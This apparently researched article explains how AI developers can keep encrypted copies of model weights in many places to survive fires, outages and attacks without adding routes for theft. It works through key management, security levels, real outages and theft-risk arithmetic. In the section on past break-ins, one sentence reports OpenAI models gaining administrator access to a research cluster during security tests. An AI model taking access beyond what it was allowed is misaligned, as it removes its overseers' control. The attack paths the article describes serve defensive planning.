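# Encrypted copies of AI model weights: surviving failures without adding ways to steal them

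## Model weights and the risks of loss and theft

Training a large AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer therefore wants copies in several places, so that no fire, outage or attack can destroy the model or stop the service that depends on it. It also wants few places from which someone could steal a copy. One design tries to serve both aims by storing encrypted copies in many places, tightly restricting access to the keys, and decrypting the weights only on machines that have proved which hardware and software they are running. This arrangement has no standard name, but most of the literature on its parts uses the term "confidential computing".

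### What weights are and why a running model needs them in the clear

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program that does this is short, and many people in a company know how it works. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which training adjusts little by little over a huge body of text. Producing the weights also accounts for most of the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

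The size of the file depends on the number of weights and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. A trillion weights at 8 bits (1 byte) each take up a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). At 16 bits each, they take up 2 TB.

The size of the leading models now protects them less from theft than RAND assumed in 2024, when it expected size to make unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a thief can compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them out. This would shrink 1 TB to between 10 and 63 gigabytes, less than many video games take up. Storing a terabyte in the cloud costs the developer a few tens of dollars a month, so cost hardly limits the number of copies it can keep.

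Encryption alone doesn't fully protect weights from theft, because in practice a model can't run on encrypted weights. Encrypted values normally look like random bits, so multiplying by them gives noise. The exception is homomorphic encryption, a family of methods that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that the key holder can decrypt. But each encrypted number is much larger than the original, and each multiplication takes much more computation. A model that uses all of its trillion weights performs about a trillion multiplications for every token, and even the many large models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time perform billions. Homomorphic encryption remains too slow for a working service at this scale.

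A live site is any place where the model is running, with its weights held in memory as usable plaintext. A terabyte of weights is too large for the memory of any one AI chip in common use, so even a single running copy is spread across a group of chips, and a busy service runs many such groups at once.

### Loss, interruption and theft

Model weights are permanently lost when no usable copy is left, for example because fire destroyed every copy or an attacker erased them all. If the copies are encrypted, losing the key also makes them all useless, however many survive. A developer that still has the data, code and computing power can train again, at a cost like those above and after a long delay, but it won't get the same model back. Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in a random order, so a second run produces different weights, and the developer has to test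 the new model's behaviour afresh.

An interruption is milder because the weights still exist, but nobody can use them for a while, perhaps because a data centre has lost power or the system that distributes keys is down. Customers mostly use commercial models over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, and they expect the model to be available at any hour. The damage grows during the outage and mostly stops when service returns.

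A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. RAND names only two other things the thief needs. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from them anyway. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Even if the developer shuts down the compromised server, replaces every key and fixes the vulnerability the thief used, the stolen weights will remain useful until better models make them obsolete.

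A developer might therefore accept an occasional outage to lower the chance of theft. It may accept a lot of downtime for a model whose capabilities would help somebody build a weapon, but much less for one that competitors will overtake within months. Extra plaintext copies protect against loss and interruption, but they also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. Encrypting the copies is meant to provide that protection without adding those places.

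### Encryption, keys and protected hardware

Encryption converts information into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The key is a number, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. As long as a terabyte file of model weights stays encrypted, its owner can protect it by guarding only those 32 bytes. However, a thief who obtains the key and any one of the encrypted copies has the entire model.

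Developers can keep keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that decrypts data internally and returns the result without revealing the key. Some modules erase their keys if anybody opens the casing. An HSM could in principle protect weights in the same way, by running the model internally and returning only its outputs, but existing HSMs are far too small and slow to run a large model. RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices for machine learning.

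Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer partial protection. A TEE is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It is designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, but this protection is only as good as the chip maker's engineering. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which hardware and software are running, so that someone can check the machine remotely before trusting it with a key. Running software inside TEEs is called confidential computing. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

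### Who might try to steal weights

A lock that defeats a bored teenager may do nothing against an intelligence agency, so any judgement of a design has to name the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff of AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights. They range from cracked passwords to bribery and military takeover, and include the extra copy that somebody made and protected less well than the original. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attackers whom a system at that level would stop:

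- SL1 likely stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers, as well as more experienced ones who attack targets indiscriminately.
- SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who put moderate effort into a target or don't aim at any target in particular.
- SL3 likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders, for example a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than a hundred of them a year.
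- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

The wording is weaker for the highest levels, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the strongest states.

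RAND introduces the parts of the encrypted-copy design at different security levels: best-effort encryption of the weights at SL1, securing all keys in a key management system at SL2, and confidential computing at SL4. These levels measure little besides resistance to theft. RAND left the availability of models outside its scope, and at SL5 engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to fix a critical fault in production. A developer that moves up the levels and follows RAND's advice to centralise its copies may reduce the risk of theft but become more vulnerable to outages.

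### The record of thefts so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and news coverage since then appears to contain none. This is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Skilled intruders also often stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

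Model weights have leaked without a break-in. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. A year later, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked weights. In both cases, people outside the company already had usable weights, so encrypting the company's own stored copies would not have prevented the leak.

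Attackers have broken into AI companies, though no break-in has led to a known theft of weights. Reuters reported in *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) that attackers compromised a widely used open-source library in May 2026 and used it to reach two employee devices at OpenAI. They took some credentials from code repositories, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of damage to its production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI also announced tighter control over access to model weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), after its own models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters during security tests in July.

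Many news stories about stolen AI are about distillation, not theft of the weights. Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". To distill a competitor's model, a company sends it millions of questions through its API and trains on the answers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House accused mostly China-based actors of such campaigns in April 2026, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the accusation in more detail. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The requests came through the American developers' own APIs, cloud providers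 and resellers that hide the customer's identity, according to Defense One (2026).

Distillation gives the imitator a different model with some of the same abilities, without copying the weights. RAND still includes it among its 38 ways to steal weights, because it captures part of what makes them valuable. The defences against it are limits on accounts and queries. Encrypting the stored weights has no effect on distillation, because the model still answers questions normally.

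### The design in outline

The developer keeps many encrypted replicas, each a full copy of the weights, in places that no single event is likely to disable together. It runs the model at only a few live sites because each of them holds the weights in plaintext. A root key stays inside hardware security modules (HSMs), where no one person can use it alone. A key service uses the root key to unlock a replica's own key, but only for a machine whose attestation shows approved hardware and software. A thief who steals a replica cannot read it without its key, and if a fire destroys one, the developer can restore it from another. An attacker might still read the weights from the memory of a live machine, and encryption adds the risk that the root key is lost or stolen.

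## Failure domains and the number of copies resilience needs

A second copy of the weights helps only if it survives the event that destroys the first. Engineers therefore consider failure domains as well as the number of copies. A failure domain is a set of equipment that one event can disable all at once, such as a rack whose machines share a power supply or a building with a single cooling plant.

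Many failure domains have little to do with distance. Two data centres a hundred kilometres apart fail together if they draw power from the same substation. A copy in Oregon and a copy in Frankfurt share neither power nor weather, but if the developer rents storage for both under one cloud account, anyone with that account's administrator password may be able to delete both. Servers on five continents that run the same software release share its bugs. Each machine belongs to several failure domains at once, so a developer can check an arrangement by taking possible events one at a time and working out which copies would survive each one.

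### Durability, availability and the case of training

Durability means the data survive, while availability means the service is running. Operators usually state availability as a share of the year, so 99.9% allows just under nine hours of downtime.

Two further measures describe how well a system recovers from a failure. The recovery time is how long the service stays down. The recovery point is the time of the latest surviving copy, and everything done after that is lost. Finished weights no longer change, so a copy made on the day of release is still exact years later, and only the recovery time remains a concern.

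Keeping backup copies of a model is harder during training. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume. Besides the weights, it contains running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustments. A common arrangement uses 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 14 TB, compared with 1 or 2 TB for the finished model. Each checkpoint also goes out of date as soon as training continues.

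Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every hour inside the data centre and sends one to another site every day. The developer then loses up to an hour of training if a machine crashes, and up to a day if a fire destroys the data centre. If the run costs $200 million and takes 100 days, each lost day wastes $2 million of computing. AI data centres typically have several tiers of storage, from local disks to cheaper bulk storage, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A single fire can destroy the checkpoints in every tier. The draft does not cover the building, its power or its cooling, which are left to separate work. Late checkpoints are nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so the copies sent off site need encryption too.

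### Why more copies stop helping

Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy for good. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all *n* copies in the same year is 0.01 to the power *n*. Now add a single event, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, that destroys every copy at once. It might be a mistaken deletion command that the storage software carries out everywhere. The developer loses the model if this event happens, or if it doesn't happen but every site fails separately:

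P(loss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

Here *p* is the 1% risk at each site and *c* is the 0.1% risk that they share.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all, independent sites | The same with a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared cause, the second copy cuts the risk to a tenth. The third lowers the remaining risk by only 9%, and the fourth by about 0.1%. Reliability engineers call the loss of several copies to one cause a common-cause failure, and the remedy is to separate the copies further. If two copies have no common cause, and each faces its own 0.1% risk on top of the 1%, both are lost in the same year about once in 8,300 years. That is about an eighth of the lowest risk that any number of copies can reach with the shared cause.

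The formula assumes that nobody replaces a lost copy during the year. If the developer replaces it within a week, two independent copies are both lost only if the second fails during that week, and the yearly risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 260,000. This requires regularly testing that each copy still works, so that somebody notices the loss. Quick replacement doesn't help against the shared cause, which leaves no copy to restore from.

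These probabilities are assumptions, because no company has a thousand years of storage records and the chance of an attack changes with politics. Actual failures give a better idea of what sites share.

### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while contractors were replacing lithium-ion batteries. The fire directly damaged 96 of the centre's 647 government systems, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. The others also went down. Before restarting them, engineers had to restore the network equipment and the air conditioning, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. The failure domain was therefore the whole data centre, not just the damaged systems.

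Of the 96 damaged systems, 95 had backups, according to Tom's Hardware. The exception was G-Drive, an internal cloud drive where officials kept their work files, and the fire destroyed its 858 TB of data. One copy in another building would have saved the data and cost very roughly $20,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

The backups preserved data but did not keep services running. Officials first expected to restore the 96 systems in about two weeks, but returning all services to normal took 95 days. A likely reason, according to the Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, is that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server that could take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. A model developer with good backups but no spare machines would likewise keep its weights but be unable to keep its services running.

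State auditors later found that unlicensed subcontractors had worked on the batteries without switching off the power to the rack. They estimated the damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the centre's own estimate. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the centre had also refused a fire safety inspection five months before the fire because its server rooms were a security zone. A rule meant to stop intruders had excluded inspectors who might have prevented the loss, and any developer that tightens access to the buildings where its weights are stored runs the same risk.

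### A software fault across three zones

To protect against a fire like Daejeon's, cloud providers divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had such zones in Northern Virginia, but they did not prevent an outage of about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded that the outage disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services.

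AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into network addresses. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's entries, each in a different zone but all working from the same series of regional plans. One copy fell far behind. A second copy finished applying the newest plan and began deleting old ones, just as the slow copy overwrote the new plan with an outdated one. The second copy then deleted the outdated plan, which was now the active one. This left DynamoDB's main regional entry without any addresses, and the automatic updates could not repair it. A single updater could not have caused this conflict, so the redundancy AWS had added for safety was part of the cause.

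Engineers restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but launches of new machines took much longer to return to normal. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its record of which ones were ready for use, and it failed under the load of rechecking them all. Customers who asked for a new machine got errors, some reading "insufficient capacity", although the servers were intact. Machines already running stayed healthy.

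No copy of the weights would have been at risk that night, but a developer with a stored copy in the region and no machines running there might have had to wait until the next day to start its model. A developer already running the model in another region could have sent its customers there. AWS customers with database replicas in other regions kept working, though the replicas lagged behind Northern Virginia. That lag would not matter for finished weights, which don't change.

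The other regions were not fully separate. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management console in those regions. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, rejected some users in every region for about an hour and a half because a defect made it look up their groups in Northern Virginia. A key-management service with a similar hidden dependency could stop every site from decrypting its copy.

### Strikes on neighbouring data centres

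On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Gulf. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three availability zones in the Emirates. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. 404 Media counted around 60 affected services.

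Standard cloud redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. If each of the three zones had an independent 1% annual chance of destruction, at least two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. That calculation is useless in a war, because the attacker chooses the targets together. The failure domain was the area the drones could reach, which crossed a national border, so a developer with one copy in the Emirates and another in Bahrain would have had both in danger.

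Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. A copy on another continent would have kept the weights safe, but keeping the service going would have required somewhere else to run it during that time.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) suffered outages within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a different explanation for each. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan blamed a software bug, while the NSA's network went down during maintenance. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked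 or caused by an attack. The failure domain for the FAA's communications was the whole country. One newly installed router at a remote site overwhelmed the national network and led to nearly 20,000 cancelled flights, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026).

Microsoft's outage on 12 November spread furthest. It began in the gateway, the servers through which users reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's statements, a code change in July had introduced a bug that made parts of a process wait for one another under heavy load. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because the test servers had fewer processor cores than the real ones. When American traffic reached its midday peak, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service,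 and traffic from the chat service Teams had been moved onto the same servers.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this combination would have been within normal operating limits without the bug. With the bug, servers froze, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which froze in turn. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding. Microsoft had divided its network to keep a failure within one region, but the overload spread across regions. Infoblox's traffic data show 32 locations around the world going offline, half of them within 14 minutes.

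Users' phones and mail programs then kept trying to connect, and the backlog made recovery harder by overwhelming servers as soon as they restarted. Infoblox measured almost 18 hours of disruption. Microsoft's official figure is nearly 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

More copies of the mailboxes would not have helped, because most users could not reach any of them. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive kept roughly normal traffic by switching to other gateways, but Exchange Online had no second route.

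An AI service can fail in the same way. In November 2025, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, temporarily cut users off from OpenAI, according to CircleID's *Cloudflare Outage Highlights Internet's Growing Single Points of Failure*. Any copies of OpenAI's models behind the same Cloudflare service would have been unreachable too.

A developer can reduce the danger from faulty updates by installing them at one site first and waiting before it updates the others. However, the delay leaves known security holes open for longer at the other sites. The pressure to update quickly is growing as AI tools find more vulnerabilities and organisations rush to patch them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

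### Storing the model and running it

A developer can make permanent loss very unlikely at little cost. It could keep one dormant copy with its main cloud provider, another with a second provider on a different continent, and a third on disks in a vault without a network connection. None of these places needs hardware that can run the model, and restoration can take days. If nothing could destroy more than one copy, and each faced the 1.1% yearly risk used above, all three would be lost in the same year about once in 750,000 years. In practice the copies always depend on something in common, most obviously the key, so a fourth or tenth copy adds little.

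Continuous service needs a second site that can run the model, with its own route to customers and enough accelerators (specialised AI chips). The developer has to secure these chips in advance because, as AWS's customers found, new machines may be unavailable during an outage. If two equal sites share the work, each needs enough chips for the full load, so the developer pays for twice the chips it normally uses. With three equal sites, 50% more chips than normal is enough for the remaining sites to cover the loss of one, and with five sites 25% is enough. The developer can use the spare chips for work it can interrupt, such as research jobs.

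Spreading the service over more sites therefore makes resilience cheaper, but each live site is another place where an attacker could steal plaintext weights. A standby site can avoid most of that exposure by keeping an encrypted copy next to its spare chips and decrypting it only when a live site fails. Loading the weights then adds some minutes to recovery, and the standby can start only if the key service is still working.

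## Counting the ways to obtain usable weights

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each additional copy raises the chance that a theft succeeds. The developer should therefore keep as few copies as its service allows.

### The case for keeping few copies

As an illustration, if each of five places has a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Destroying the model is harder because an attacker would have to reach all five places.

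How much an extra copy adds to the risk of theft depends on whether the places have different weaknesses. If the entire 2% came from one flaw common to all five, an attacker who could break into one could break into the rest, and the overall risk would stay at 2%. A developer that wants resilience avoids common flaws by using different cloud providers and chips, but this gives thieves a separate chance at each place. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The article calls weights "only as secure as the least secure chip or data center" that runs them, which slightly understates the risk. If one site has a 6% risk and another has an independent 2% risk, the combined risk is 7.9%.

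Using fewer sites also costs less, because the developer must pay for much of the protection separately at each one. At SL4, for example, RAND recommends that people and digital systems guard every access route at all times. At SL5 it adds frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, with staff checking every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

Suppose a site's risk of theft is inversely proportional to what the developer spends on securing it, and spending the whole budget on one site would reduce its risk to 2%. Splitting that budget equally among five sites would give each a 10% risk, and the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. This overstates the risk, because the developer writes its security software only once and one team of specialists can serve several sites. With a fixed budget, the risk for five sites is probably between 9.6% (if each site's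 risk stayed at 2%) and 41%.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) shows how much effort one strongly defended site can take. It proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, divided into strictly separated parts and linked by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. In 2024 RAND called SL5 unachievable, but it now considers such facilities buildable with proven technology. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial service that changes its software every week would struggle under those limits.

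### RAND's advice on copies

RAND's 2024 report recommends centralising weights from SL2 upwards, which means keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. A security team can hardly monitor a copy it doesn't know about. Researchers at an SL2 company may still copy weights to another internal server, but the copy must meet the same security rules, and the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for such copies.

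At SL3, the developer keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and the public service may each have their own copy, but only 20 people can make a new one. Setting up a full copy, for example in a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. SL4 still allows several protected setups, each with its own copy, and a setup can be as small as one device or as large as a data centre.

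RAND therefore sets no fixed limit on the number of copies and focuses on who can create them. This kind of control suits weights because, as RAND pointed out in a later report, a developer can centralise them on secured servers, whereas the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents and conversations.

### What encryption changes

The argument for keeping few copies assumes that a thief can use any copy he takes. In 2007, robbers broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, according to RAND. If those servers had held model weights, the robbers would have had a usable model unless the weights were stored as ciphertext, meaning encrypted data, and the key was kept elsewhere.

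Stolen ciphertext still carries some risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores the encrypted file and waits for the key to leak or for somebody to break the encryption. The encryption therefore has to hold until the model is no longer worth stealing. This risk gives RAND's advice to keep track of copies some value for encrypted replicas too, though losing one is far less serious than losing a plaintext copy.

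Reliability engineers studied the same conflict between preventing theft and preventing destruction before large language models existed. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) considers information divided into blocks and stored in separate places. A thief needs every block, so more blocks make theft harder. But losing any block makes the information useless, so the owner also keeps spare copies of each. The method searches for arrangements that no alternative beats on theft, destruction and cost all at once.

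Splitting a file and copying the blocks can reduce the risks of both theft and loss. Suppose we divide a file into two blocks and keep two copies of each, with one copy at each of four independent sites. If each site has a 2% risk of theft, a thief has a 3.96% chance of getting at least one copy of a given block and a 0.16% chance of getting both blocks. If each site also has a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of losing both copies of either block is 0.02%. A single site with the whole file would have a 2% risk of theft and a 1% risk of destruction.

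Encryption similarly splits the weights into ciphertext that the developer can copy widely and a short key that it guards closely. This split does not protect the weights at a live site, because a machine there has to combine the two.

### Plaintext paths

The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the risk of theft. A better measure starts from plaintext paths. A plaintext path is a set of compromises that together give an attacker usable weights, but would not if any one were missing. Breaking into the memory of a live machine is a path with one compromise, while stealing a replica and gaining the use of its key is a path with two.

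Five encrypted replicas that share a key create five paths to usable weights, each requiring both a replica and the key. The chance that at least one path succeeds therefore cannot exceed the chance of obtaining the key, no matter how many replicas there are. But each extra live machine adds a path that an attacker can complete without the others.

Longer paths are harder to complete, so a developer needs two independent layers of security at RAND's SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting through each of two independent layers, the chance of getting through both is 0.04%. But an attacker can avoid these layers if there is a shorter path elsewhere. RAND notes that a less secure extra copy lets someone steal the weights even if the developer protects everything else well.

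Of the ways to obtain usable weights, live machines are the hardest to remove, because the service depends on them. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. It let a malicious program read data that another program had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights. Encrypting the files on disk would not have prevented this, because the flaw exposed data already in use.

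Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, since a thief who obtains it can decrypt them all. Separate keys help if the thief has only one replica and gets the key to a different one, but they help much less if the thief has every replica, because any one key is then enough to decrypt the whole model. Five separately held keys, each with a 0.1% yearly risk of theft, would then give a combined yearly risk of about 0.5%. Replacing a key doesn't stop the old one from decrypting old ciphertext, so the developer has to destroy keys it no longer needs.

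An attacker may not need to steal a key. The key service unlocks a key according to a release policy, and anyone who can edit that policy can in effect decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its keys with AWS. In that case, one stolen administrator account is enough to complete what looked like a two-step path. The attacker can use it to find the weights in storage, identify the key that protects them, add himself to the key's release policy and decrypt the weights.

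Emergency procedures can create the same kind of shortcut. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people in technical operations, legal departments or law enforcement may have "break glass" access to every relevant key. RAND worries about this access because it bypasses many other defences and because some of those departments know little about technology. At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover a key.

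An attacker can also target the system that builds the software. If they insert malicious code before the developer approves the software, a machine running it can pass every check and then send them the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build system "an extremely fruitful target". If the developer retires a version of the software because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the release policy, an attacker can also obtain the weights by starting that version and exploiting the flaw.

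Stealing a forgotten copy takes no such ingenuity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only the time when the model is running, and they warn that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights altogether. Other organisations have lost data this way. Attackers got Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and thieves took a US government employee's laptop with personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members, as RAND recounts. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' own hardware, including laptops, sometimes still holds model weights, and expects developers to move towards keeping them only in data centres.

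The last path is to steal plaintext left over from training. Training usually produces plaintext weights, which the developer then encrypts for distribution. If nobody deletes the original weights or the checkpoints saved during training, a thief can take those and ignore the encrypted replicas. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer either harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext as soon as it has made the encrypted copy, or train the model inside protected hardware from the start. Destroying the plaintext also removes a backup that would still work if the developer lost its keys, so the developer should first check that it can decrypt and run the encrypted copy.

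### Three designs compared

The following example compares three designs, using assumed probabilities to show how the risks combine. Each site with plaintext weights has a 2% yearly risk of theft, whether it runs the model or only stores it. The key has a 0.1% yearly risk, which must cover every way an attacker could use it, including by changing the release policy. The example also assumes that these risks are independent.

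The first design keeps plaintext weights at five sites. The second, a vault, keeps the only copy at one site and runs the model there. The third has five encrypted replicas and runs the model at two of the five sites. For this third design, assume also that thieves have already stolen all the ciphertext, so that anyone who obtains the key has the model. This is pessimistic, but it avoids having to guess how well each replica is guarded. The yearly risk of theft is:

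P(theft) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ × (1 − *k*)

Here *p* is the 2% risk at each plaintext site, *m* is the number of such sites and *k* is the risk to the key. *k* is zero for the two designs without encryption because they have no key. For the encrypted design, the result is 1 − 0.98² × 0.999, or about 4.1%.

The table also covers a case where a flaw shared by all sites gives an attacker a further 1% chance of stealing the weights, whichever design is used. The last two rows vary the number of live sites in the encrypted design.

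| Design | Sites with plaintext | Yearly theft risk | With a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five plaintext sites | 5 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| One vault | 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Five encrypted replicas, two live sites | 2 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Five encrypted replicas, one live site | 1 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Five encrypted replicas, five live sites | 5 | 9.7% | 10.6% |

The encrypted design with two live sites has less than half the theft risk of five plaintext sites but about twice that of the vault. Almost all the difference comes from the number of live sites. Adding a hundred encrypted replicas would leave the 4.1% unchanged, because the calculation already assumes that thieves have every replica. If all five sites run the model, encryption slightly increases the total risk, because the key gives thieves another way to obtain usable weights without removing any existing one.

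Protection against permanent loss adds much less theft risk than continuous service does. Going from the vault to one live site with four dormant encrypted replicas raises the theft risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a fire at the live site no longer destroys the model. Making a second site live adds another 2 points. A standby site that holds plaintext for only two weeks a year adds less than 0.1 points if its risk is spread evenly over time. That estimate could be too low, because an attacker who has prepared a break-in at the standby might cause an outage elsewhere to make the developer decrypt the weights there.

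The shared flaw adds about one percentage point to the risk of every design, so five plaintext sites carry 3.5 times the vault's risk instead of 4.8 times. Shutting down sites doesn't reduce the risk from such a flaw as long as one vulnerable site remains. The developer has to fix the flaw or vary the hardware and software across its sites, and varying them brings back the separate weaknesses described above.

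The risk assumed for the key has little effect on the result. It would have to rise from 0.1% to 5.9% a year before the encrypted design with two live sites was as risky as five plaintext sites. Forgotten copies have a much larger effect. One neglected plaintext backup with a 10% yearly risk would raise the design's total from 4.1% to 13.7%, well above the figure for five guarded plaintext sites. Searching for such a backup may therefore reduce the total risk more than closing a live site.

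Against a determined attacker, 2% may be far too low. RAND's experts estimated a single attacker's chance of success with each method against a given target. For bribery and extortion, they put the chance at 60–80% for criminal syndicates and above 80% for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each plaintext site, the total risk of theft would be 97% with five sites, 75% with two live sites and 50% with the vault. Fewer sites would still help, but no developer could rely on a vault that fails half the time. The developer would first have to make each site much harder to break into.

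### Objections to relying on one site

A vault is a single target for anyone who wants to destroy the model or stop its use. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the policy institute IAPS describes AI data centres as tempting targets for both theft and sabotage by states such as China and Russia. The non-profit SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for defending AI systems against the strongest attackers. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that some states would want to steal a model that can automate AI research, while others would want to stop a rival from having it. The draft plans for attacks with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It treats availability as a goal alongside secrecy, but it confines each enclave with direct access to the weights to a single facility.

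A better building may not be enough against such an attacker. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked ways to improve AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets most important, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Protected hardware can make weights harder to steal from each live site, but it doesn't protect the site from bombing.

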